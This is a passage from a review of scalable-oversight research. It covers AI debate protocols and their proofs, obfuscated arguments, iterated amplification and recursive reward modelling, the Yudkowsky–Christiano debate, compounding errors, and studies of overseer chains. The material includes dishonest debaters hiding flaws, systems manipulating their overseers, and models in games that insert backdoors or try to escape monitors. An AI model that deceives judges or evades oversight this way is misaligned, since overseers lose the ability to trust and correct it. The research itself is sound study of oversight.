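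Irving and his co-authors proved more generally that for every problem in *PSPACE*, there is a *polynomial-time* judge before whom optimal debate gives the right answer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process over exponentially many steps.

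The proof starts with short exchanges and extends them. Without advice, the judge can settle only the questions she can solve herself in polynomial time. If Alice may offer a solution, the judge can settle any question whose solutions she can check. If Bob may reply, she can settle questions of the form "does Alice have a move that no reply by Bob defeats?" Each further turn adds another move or reply to the question, and when the number of turns may grow polynomially, these questions are exactly the problems in PSPACE.

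Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. In their one, modest experiment, an image classifier had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing players chose the pixels.

### Cross-examination and the 23-bit judge

In the prime-counting debate, Alice could wait to see which half Bob disputed before deciding where to hide the false prime. *Cross-examination* prevents this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes it as a remedy for debaters who use an ambiguous word early on and choose its meaning later. The software saves a copy of the debater when she makes a statement. Her opponent can later question this copy, which doesn't know which branch the debate has taken since. A dishonest debater must therefore commit to every detail in advance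 or risk contradicting herself.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge then has to read. They represent the computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1.

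1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, either because its value doesn't follow from its inputs or because it is the output gate and Alice has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs. She rules for Bob if he is right about that gate and for Alice if he isn't.

If the true output is 0, Alice can write down the correct values, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1 and Alice writes 0, at least one gate's value must not follow from its inputs. If every value did follow, starting from the original inputs, which the judge can look up, the output would be 1. Bob can point to that gate, so whoever is telling the truth can always win.

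Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits, and the judge reads three more, so she needs at most

log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

A circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling its size adds one.

The paper also shows that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those a judge can decide after reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, about 20 queries are enough, regardless of the problem's complexity. About 20 is the best case, since no judge can manage with fewer when every bit of the input matters. If the judge's own procedure for such an input took a trillion gates, the bound would be 43 bits. That is still very little to read, but a step in an ordinary argument is a sentence with a context, and a person has to read more than four bits to judge one.

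### Debaters with limited computing power

All of this still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest side. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial time to beat a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the number of questions that people have to answer stays constant however long the computation is.

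One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice carries out the review and writes down every step. At one point she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method, and she estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this step, people rate the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The protocol therefore counts her step as correct if she predicts the raters correctly, whether or not the study really has the flaw.

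A constant number of questions can still be large. When human answers vary, the number depends on *K*, which measures how far a small shift in those answers can move the final result. With *K* = 1, a shift of one percentage point in people's answers moves the result by at most one point. Even then, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, and that number grows with *K*². Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that a small number of human judgements will be enough.

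The method's main drawback is how much work it requires of the debaters. Alice has to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, so for the software example she would have to document why every piece of the code works. This rules out arguments too long to write down, which are what made debate seem so powerful.

### What the theorems take for granted

These theorems limit how much a person has to read, but they don't guarantee that she reads it correctly. A hurried judge might take 51 for a prime, and Alice's lie would then win even though Bob had made no mistake. The proofs rule this out by defining the human answer to a leaf question as correct. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list wrong human answers to some questions as an open problem.

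They also assume that the honest player can find the flaw. Bob chose the correct half of the range every time because he knew the true counts. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method could give him those counts in a reasonable time. He might know that Alice's total was wrong but have to guess which half to dispute. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this difficulty only by having Alice write out everything, so that Bob can check each step.

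### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. The judges had passed a test of careful reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that every step had a small chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge sees almost the same exchange in both cases.

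Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could also factor the number. They don't think this particular trick would work in a real debate, because the judge could learn to distrust claims about factors.

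More generally, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would support her answer and has about an even chance of being true. In a simple version from logic, she defends a false claim *F* by picking a statement *A* that nobody can settle and asserting "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The second assertion is false only if *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and finding out which requires settling *A*. With a slightly longer version of the trick, she can defend each assertion with two more without adding a second falsehood. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one.

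The physics arguments were less tidy, and the honest ones were long as well. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had 20 to 30 claims with only part of the tree complete. In one of them, the debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf question was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask. Long arguments are fragile for anyone because small doubts about each step compound. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps and a judge is 99% sure of each, she should be only 37% sure of the conclusion.

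The experiment shows that skilled people can produce obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but not how often they succeed. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rate and didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debaters may also have missed shorter or stronger arguments for their side.

Their reason for expecting the problem elsewhere seems stronger than the experiment itself. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Her confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. When somebody gives her a long argument built from a layperson's concepts, she can tell from her expertise that the conclusion is wrong, but not which step is faulty.

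### Making Alice find the error

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol called *prover-estimator debate* to address this problem. In it, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
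4. Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives new probabilities. These imply a probability for the subclaim above them. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward proportional to the difference.
5. At the bottom, the human answer replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. His answers are consistent, and they imply that Alice's overall claim is false. To earn a large reward, she has to name a subclaim on which he is badly wrong. Whichever she picks is almost certainly true, so his 99% is off by only one percentage point, her reward is tiny, and an error that neither player can find no longer helps her.

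But Bob can give the same estimates when all 100 subclaims are true. Alice can again show only that he is off by a single point, so she gains almost nothing from a sound argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. In the example, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 100.

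A majority vote is much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To reverse the result, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong. Even if the errors always occur together, each supporting study has to be wrong with probability ¼ for the result to change with certainty, so ρ is 4.

If Alice has a stable decomposition whose subclaims she can answer, honesty gives her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) per debate, where *d* is the number of rounds. If she often lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below this and needs only moderately more computing power than hers. Bob can do this even when Alice's argument is unstable, but stability matters for whether true arguments win.

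The proof does not provide a training recipe. The computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. At *q* = 10 this factor is already about a billion, so the theorem is useful only for splits into a few subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one by her reward. The proof also constructs Bob by correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. It shows that a good enough Bob exists but does not show that training will find him. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. The July 2026 version fixes this.

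This protocol solves only part of the original problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, but under it Alice loses with either kind if it is unstable, even when both players know that her answer is right. Training would stop rewarding obfuscation, but developers also could not reward some correct answers.

### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler method. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and doesn't have to know which are false. He can then use a standard calculation to work out how often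 to pick each one.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a question support an assumption, when at most half do. She must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so if Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could create the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument itself.

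If every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* after *d* rounds. If Alice splits each claim into 99 subclaims for three rounds, the complete tree has 970,299 leaf questions. One run of the debate ends in just one of these questions and, with ρ = 4, catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so 191 runs catch it with probability at least 95%. This leaves little room for human error, since a person who gets 2% of leaf questions wrong would fail an honest Alice in about 2% of runs, while a single run is only guaranteed to catch a dishonest Alice about 1.6% of the time.

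The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good behaviour only on average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. This is stronger than an honest equilibrium, where honesty has to be best only against an honest opponent. The difference matters for training because a half-trained opponent will not play optimally. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting to her.

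Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If the most robust available decomposition has sensitivity ρ at every split, any reliable protocol needs on the order of ρ^*d* queries about human judgement, including those that Bob answers himself by predicting what people would say. Like all the earlier theory, the result assumes that players can query human judgement but not look inside it. Doing better would require dropping that assumption or finding a way to use Bob's own ability to solve the problem.

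| Protocol | What Bob must be able to do | What the human reads | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the false branch at every split | One leaf question | Players with unlimited computing power |
| Written-out circuit | Find one wrong gate | log₂ *s* + 3 bits | Players with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check the written steps | A constant number of judgements | Alice writes out the whole argument |
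| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that Alice can't fault | One leaf question per debate | Stable arguments, few subclaims per split |
| Instance-optimal debate (Li and colleagues) | See how the conclusion depends on the subclaims | One leaf question per run, over many runs | Stable arguments |

### Whether real tasks split

The theorems apply to tasks that already have a suitable decomposition. Finding out whether everyday intellectual work has one requires experiments, and most of the experiments with people are several years old.

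Ought, a non-profit research lab, studied the idea from about 2018 under the name *factored cognition*. Its researchers divided puzzles, programming problems and reading tasks among people who each saw only a small part and worked on it for a few minutes. A participant who took over a half-finished program, for example, had only the notes earlier participants had left. The experiments were small and exploratory, and didn't settle whether the approach works for hard, open-ended questions.

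In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used decomposition to summarise whole books. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People gave training feedback on the individual steps, so they could supervise the summary of a novel without having read the book. The model's summaries were sensible on the whole, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context, and only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people.

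Part of this gap was due to the model, which was very weak by today's standards, but some of it plausibly came from the decomposition. A remark in the second chapter may matter only because of what happens in the thirtieth, and a person who compares two summaries of the second chapter can't know that. She will correctly reward the one that reads better as an account of that chapter, and the summary of the whole book will be worse as a result.

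More recently, the website experiments by Zhou and colleagues, mostly with simulated users, suggested that splitting a task can help people say what they want. But choosing features for a website leaves more room for error than finding a flaw in an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as their 2026 theorem predicts.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims fall into two kinds. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, but it can go to a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs. Scientific and legal conclusions mostly rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, so they may be stable enough for debate. If that is right, people would never have to judge the most fragile steps themselves.

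### Judgements that depend on the whole

A research plan fits neither kind well. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that carries out a project in quantitative social science. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report the most surprising one. The fault is in how it selected that result, but every calculation may be correct, so a debate that narrows to any one of them will reveal no error.

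Bob can still win this debate if he makes the selection a separate subclaim, for instance by asking how many subgroups the agent examined before it chose this one. A person could answer that from a log. For such cases, Barnes and Christiano added a general rule that debaters may argue in any round about whether the answers so far, taken together, favour the conclusion. The judge must then assess the whole again, but only on the scale of one round's claims.

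People also have to approve the rule for combining the answers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, all parties agree on this rule at the start, and a person must be able to verify that correct answers to the subclaims give a correct answer to the main claim. Going by what the majority of published papers found is at least an easy rule to state, though published papers may not be a fair sample of the evidence. For judging the quality of a research plan, it is hard to think of any rule that experts would accept.

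The nearest candidate is the rule that every necessary part must be sound, because one serious flaw can make a plan worthless. If the treated group in an experiment was healthier than the control group from the start, good statistics hardly matter. But this rule is the most sensitive one possible, and a plan with 50 necessary parts has a ρ of 50. Alice can lower ρ by adding a pilot study or a second way of measuring the outcome, so that no single failure ruins the plan. This would often improve the plan as well.

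Redundancy doesn't help the judge decide whether the project is worth doing. An experienced researcher may recognise a dead end because she has seen many, but have no steps to show the judge. A model might learn the same intuition from its training data and have the same trouble defending it. Alice loses if she can't make her argument stable, even when she is right, so this kind of training may favour plans that are easy to defend piece by piece over better plans that are not.

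## Recursive amplification: whether the overseer can grow with the policy

Decomposition gives a person smaller questions, but she doesn't get better at answering them during training. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling give her help that does improve, because the newest model after each round of training assists her in the next. Together, she and these models might keep pace with the policy.

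### The two loops

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification for a model that answers questions. *M*ₙ is the model after *n* rounds, and *M*₀ answers at random.

1. A person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help her answer it.
2. A copy of *M*ₙ answers the smaller question. She reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
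3. She combines what she has learned into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train *M*ₙ₊₁ to give that answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. She receives copies of *M*ₙ₊₁, and the process repeats.

In the first round the copies are useless, so she answers what she can alone, and *M*₁ learns to imitate her. If she asks three smaller questions each time, *M*₂ imitates a person with three assistants, and *M*₃ imitates a person whose assistants each have three of their own. *M*₆ imitates a tree of 364 people, 243 of whom answer leaf questions. Each round adds one level and compresses the result into a single model, so nobody has to run the whole tree.

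Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask which design costs more, which is more useful and what could go wrong with each. Later helpers can split the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person still has to decide how much a cheaper system is worth if it serves some districts badly. Because there is no external score for a good answer, the model learns what one is only from how the person combines the parts.

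To save her time, the developers also train a second model to predict which questions she would ask and how she would combine the answers, and this model then produces the training data in her place. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that the amplification step doesn't always need a human. But a model that imitates her well will also copy her mistakes and add some of its own.

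*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a similar loop from verdicts instead of answers. Here *A*ₖ is the agent trained in round *k*.

1. A person rates outputs on a task she can judge alone. Developers train a reward model on her ratings and use it to train *A*₁.
2. On a harder task, *A*₁ helps her evaluate the outputs, for instance by summarising them or checking details.
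3. Developers train a new reward model on these assisted ratings and use it to train *A*₂.
4. *A*₂ helps her rate the outputs of *A*₃, and so on.

Only the first agent learns from purely human feedback, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023). If the harder task is to write a fantasy novel, the assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and together they spare the person from reading every draft.

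| | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What the next model learns from | The assisted person's answers | A reward model of the assisted person's verdicts |
| What grows each round | Ability of the copies, and the size of the tree they stand for | Ability of the assistants, and the difficulty of the task |
| What stays the same | Her skill at dividing questions and combining answers | Her skill at deciding what to check and whether the reports justify approval |

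The choice between imitation and reward affects judge hacking, because an agent trained on rewards gains by finding an answer the person would wrongly approve, while a model that only imitates does not. The reward-trained agent may also find good solutions that the person and her helpers would never have produced. The two schemes may be closer in practice than the table implies, because Christiano and colleagues expect many important applications of amplification to use a learned reward as well.

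Leike and colleagues expect the person's share of the evaluation to shrink as the assistants take over more details, which makes her remaining decisions matter more. If she forgets to have an aspect of the work assessed, the next agent may optimise it in any direction. For example, if no assistant checks for plagiarism, an author agent might copy its best scenes from published novels. They suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the division omits, but she would still have to recognise a good objection.

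### What the first experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic problems. In one, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to compute where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 60 shuffles, one can ask where it goes after 30, then ask the same question from the new position. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions.

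This was good evidence that the loop can be stable even though the model learns from a target that keeps changing. It did not test people, because a hand-written program divided the questions and combined the answers. The program also always received the correct answer to leaf questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, so the design ruled out human error at the leaves.

### The case that there is no ceiling

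The argument for amplification requires only a small gain in each round. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone, even if the collaboration is very inefficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn by imitating a system better than itself. Gains of 10% a round would compound to more than tenfold after 25 rounds, though nothing guarantees that they would stay that large.

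Human organisations partly support this assumption, since they often solve problems that no member could solve alone. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees. They can work one after another on a task that can't be done in parallel, and they have no careers or office politics to distract them.

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano explains that the improved system may use a huge amount of computation. It can include any number of copies of the old model, and people can also work on the problem. Only the later training step has to make the result efficient enough to use.

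Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* describes an idealised version of recursive amplification. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano calls this system HCH, and he considers it the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also a "pretty problematic" one. No copy is cleverer than the original Hugh, so all the improvement comes from the number of copies and how they divide the work.

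Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as she likes. He doesn't regard this limit as a serious objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time. On this view, any ceiling is far above what one person can do in a lifetime.

The safety argument works like a proof by induction. The person can supervise the first model because it is weak. If each trustworthy model, with her help, can train a slightly stronger one that is also trustworthy, the chain can continue indefinitely. She never has to judge a superhuman system alone, because the models helping her are always almost as capable as the one in training. Leike and colleagues also compare the argument to induction, on the condition that errors stay bounded from one round to the next.

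### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Christiano's plan at length, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky thought the idea was important, but he didn't see how small, safe steps could add up to a system that was both powerful and safe.

Yudkowsky imagined a long succession of workers who each live for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. No everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to use it in a design. He could see the workers succeeding only if they followed rules that carried out the reasoning without any of them understanding it.

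That would undermine the safety argument, because well-meaning workers can't steer a plan away from harm if none of them understands it. Similarly, a clerk who knows no Chinese could, with enough rules, answer letters in Chinese, but he couldn't use the rules to tell anyone which restaurant he likes.

Yudkowsky also questioned a comparison of amplification with AlphaGo. AlphaGo's network proposes moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then learns to predict the improved moves. This resembles amplification, but in Go the rules determine who won. An amplified person has no such outside check and can only ask more copies of herself. If her thinking stops improving at some point, the copies will confirm whatever opinion she has reached, right or wrong.

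Another problem would arise if the assembled system started searching for whatever its members approve of. Yudkowsky expected a system much cleverer than its members to manipulate them, which would be judge hacking inside the overseer. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, and said amplification works only if it can raise capability without that kind of search.

Yudkowsky and Christiano partly agreed about imitation. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a decent person would be just as decent. But he argued that producing one takes an AI more capable than the person, and that an imperfect imitation might look right while hiding something harmful. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He wanted a more capable overseer to inspect how the model had reached its output, and separate methods to find situations where the model was likely to fail. He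 described both as hard unsolved problems.

In the discussion that followed, one defender said the criticism overlooked how small each step is, because developers would use a trustworthy system to train one only slightly more capable. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that even the first, weak model has to come from a powerful learning process, which might already produce a model with aims of its own. The induction would then fail at its starting point, where only a person is supervising.

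Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether difficult thinking can be divided into steps that make sense to the person who takes them. If it can, human judgement applies to every decision the system makes. Otherwise, the system either misses some insights or reaches them by a process that nobody in it understands. Christiano called this a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which their predictions differed.

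The length of each human step affects both sides of the argument. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty somewhat, though he thought it could still go wrong in other ways. But developers can't collect enough training examples if each one takes a person a month. Shorter steps give more data but leave the person less time to understand the task. Helpers that explain things well would ease this trade-off, though the person would then have to trust explanations of subjects she had only just learned.

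### How random errors accumulate

Even if every question can be divided, small mistakes may ruin the answer. Suppose each question splits into three for five levels, giving 3⁵ = 243 leaf questions, and the final answer needs all of them right. If people answer each one correctly 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct final answer is

0.99²⁴³ ≈ 0.087.

This is about 9%. Now let three people answer each leaf question independently and take the majority. At least two of them are right with probability

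0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997,

and 0.9997²⁴³ is about 93%.

| Levels | Leaf questions | All right, one answer each | All right, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 76.2% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 81 | 44.3% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 243 | 8.7% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 729 | 0.07% | 80.5% |

With five votes per question, the chance at five levels rises to 99.8%. Removing independent errors therefore takes relatively few votes, since the number needed grows only about as fast as the number of levels. But voting doesn't remove errors that the voters share. If half of each person's errors are ones that everybody makes, no number of votes will raise the chance at five levels above 30%.

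People also combine the answers, three at a time, at 121 points in the same tree. If they get each combination right 99% of the time too, the chance that a single pass is entirely correct falls from 9% to under 3%.

Requiring every leaf to be right is the worst case. Many conclusions survive a few mistakes, and a person may notice that an answer from below can't be right. Whether errors accumulate over many rounds depends on how often she does. Suppose a wrong answer to any of *b* smaller questions spoils the result unless she catches and corrects it, which she does a share *r* of the time. She also makes fresh errors of her own at a rate *c*. While errors are rare, the error rate *e* changes from one level to the next roughly as

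*e*ₙ₊₁ = *b*(1 − *r*)*e*ₙ + *c*.

If each question is split into three smaller ones, the error rate stays bounded only if she catches more than two thirds of the errors. If she catches 80% and *c* is 1%, the error rate never exceeds 2.5%. If she catches half, the rate starts at 1%, reaches about 21% after five levels, and keeps growing.

The amplification loop does not automatically raise *r*. More capable helpers make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are probably harder for the same person to notice. The program used by Christiano and colleagues had a good check. When it searched for the shortest path between two points in a network, it tested whether the proposed next point was connected to the current one, and returned a question mark if it wasn't. Accuracy still fell slightly with each level, because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers at the level below.

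In real training, the next model learns the amplified system's wrong answers along with its right ones, and all its copies share them. Asking three copies therefore doesn't provide three independent opinions. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from round to round or can be damped. They suggest using several separately trained agents, or training agents to search for each other's mistakes.

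### Chains of overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often a chain of overseers would succeed. Language models of different strengths played against one another in four games, both as the overseer (the "Guard") and as the model trying to defeat it (the "Houdini"). Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helped. A simple counting game followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted the lines and extended them without assuming that ratings would level off.

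They then calculated the chance that a Guard could control a Houdini 400 points above it in general Elo. Under ordinary Elo, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games out of eleven.

| Game | What the Guard does | What the Houdini does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the hidden enemy among the players | Hides and eliminates the others | 13.5% |
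| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Argues for an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Looks for sabotage in a program | Inserts a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors an AI in an imagined company | Tries to escape | 9.4% |

These figures already use the best number of links for each game. The result for Debate looks better than the others only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random Guard in the other games almost never wins. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened, and in Debate they approached 50%.

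The games also differed in who benefited from greater ability. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more from it than Guards did, mostly because stronger Houdinis more often wrote a backdoor that worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat, as they should when models argue against each other. That is encouraging if developers can replace the judge with a stronger model, but replacing a human judge means giving up the human verdict.

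In a chain, a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next one. Every link has to hold. In the simplest case of their formula, a point of general Elo adds one point to both ratings within the game. The chance that a chain of *n* links succeeds is then

*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *a*)/400)]^(−*n*),

where Δ is the total gap in general Elo, and *a* is the Guard's rating advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The following table applies this formula to an invented gap of 1,000 points.

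| Links | Guard's advantage of 600 points | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 44% | almost zero |

More links make each step easier but add chances to fail. If the Guard has a large enough advantage, a chain of moderate length works much better than a single link. Without an advantage, each Guard is weaker in the game than its Houdini, and dividing the gap makes oversight more likely to fail. A chain therefore helps overseers control a wider gap only when they already have an advantage.

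A chain is also limited by its first overseer, who in most proposals is a person. If she controls the first model 80% of the time, the whole chain can succeed at most 80% of the time, even if every later Guard is perfect. Later Guards are unlikely to correct her mistake, because the model that deceived her is now the trusted Guard. However, she faces only the weakest model in the chain, and developers can give her a lot of time to oversee it.

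Engels and colleagues tested only AI players, so they did not estimate this human link. In Wargames, an AI narrator also decided whether the Houdini had escaped. The researchers prompted the models to misbehave rather than training them to do it, and the strongest models from early 2025 are well behind current ones. They simulated only single links, then multiplied the results as if the links were independent, but real failures might compound or cancel out. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about future systems, but the problem of multiplying many imperfect links would remain with better models.

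Engels and colleagues point out that developers may need such a chain again for each new generation of systems, so the risk accumulates. If each chain has a 10% chance of failing and a failure is permanent, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure is about 48%.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) put people at successive levels of evaluation. They hypothesised that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of critiques is easier still. (This is a different group from the researchers who compared human judgements before and after RLHF.)

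Two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. Another person read both answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. Someone else then read two such critiques along with the original answers and did the same. In two of the five tasks, a third level followed. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked as data annotators. Each task had 64 questions.

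| Percentage correct, people judging people | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| College English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

Some of this improvement comes from extra work, since a verdict at the third level draws on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same effort. A vote among first answers scored 85.9% in mathematics and 57.0% in English, so the layers of critique improved accuracy beyond what voting alone achieved.

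The evidence that further levels help is weaker. The second level's advantage over a vote among ordinary critiques that took equal effort was between zero and 2.6 points on four of the five tasks, or at most about two questions. On the fifth, mathematics, it was four points. Going from the second level to the third added two correct answers out of 64 in mathematics and four in English.

The researchers then asked the same people to judge AI output on harder questions. Two versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, wrote the answers and all the critiques below the human's level. The people answering alone did worse than the models.

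| Percentage correct, people judging AI output | Person alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People gained a lot from seeing AI answers. In most cases they also did better than the AI output they were judging, by up to 8.6 points, so they weren't simply copying it. But results were worse at the third level than at the second in three of the four rows. One question is worth 1.6 points, so these declines amount to only one to three questions and may be chance. Still, the results don't establish that evaluation keeps getting easier with every level.

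When AI models did all the judging, an early error could survive. If both of the inputs to a critique were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B recovered the correct answer 1.1% of the time at the first level and 1.3% at the third. Gemma 2 9B, another small open model, recovered it 13.6% of the time at the first level but 2.7% at the third. When one input was right and the other wrong, both models chose correctly about half the time at the third level.

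These are small models from 2024, and stronger critics would probably recover more often. But additional levels helped these models little when the inputs agreed on a mistake, because each new critique started from the reasoning that had produced the mistake. A person at the top can reject both critiques, but average accuracy doesn't measure how often people did so when both were wrong, which is when oversight depends most on the human step.

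## Shared human errors: where the fixed human step lets dishonest play return

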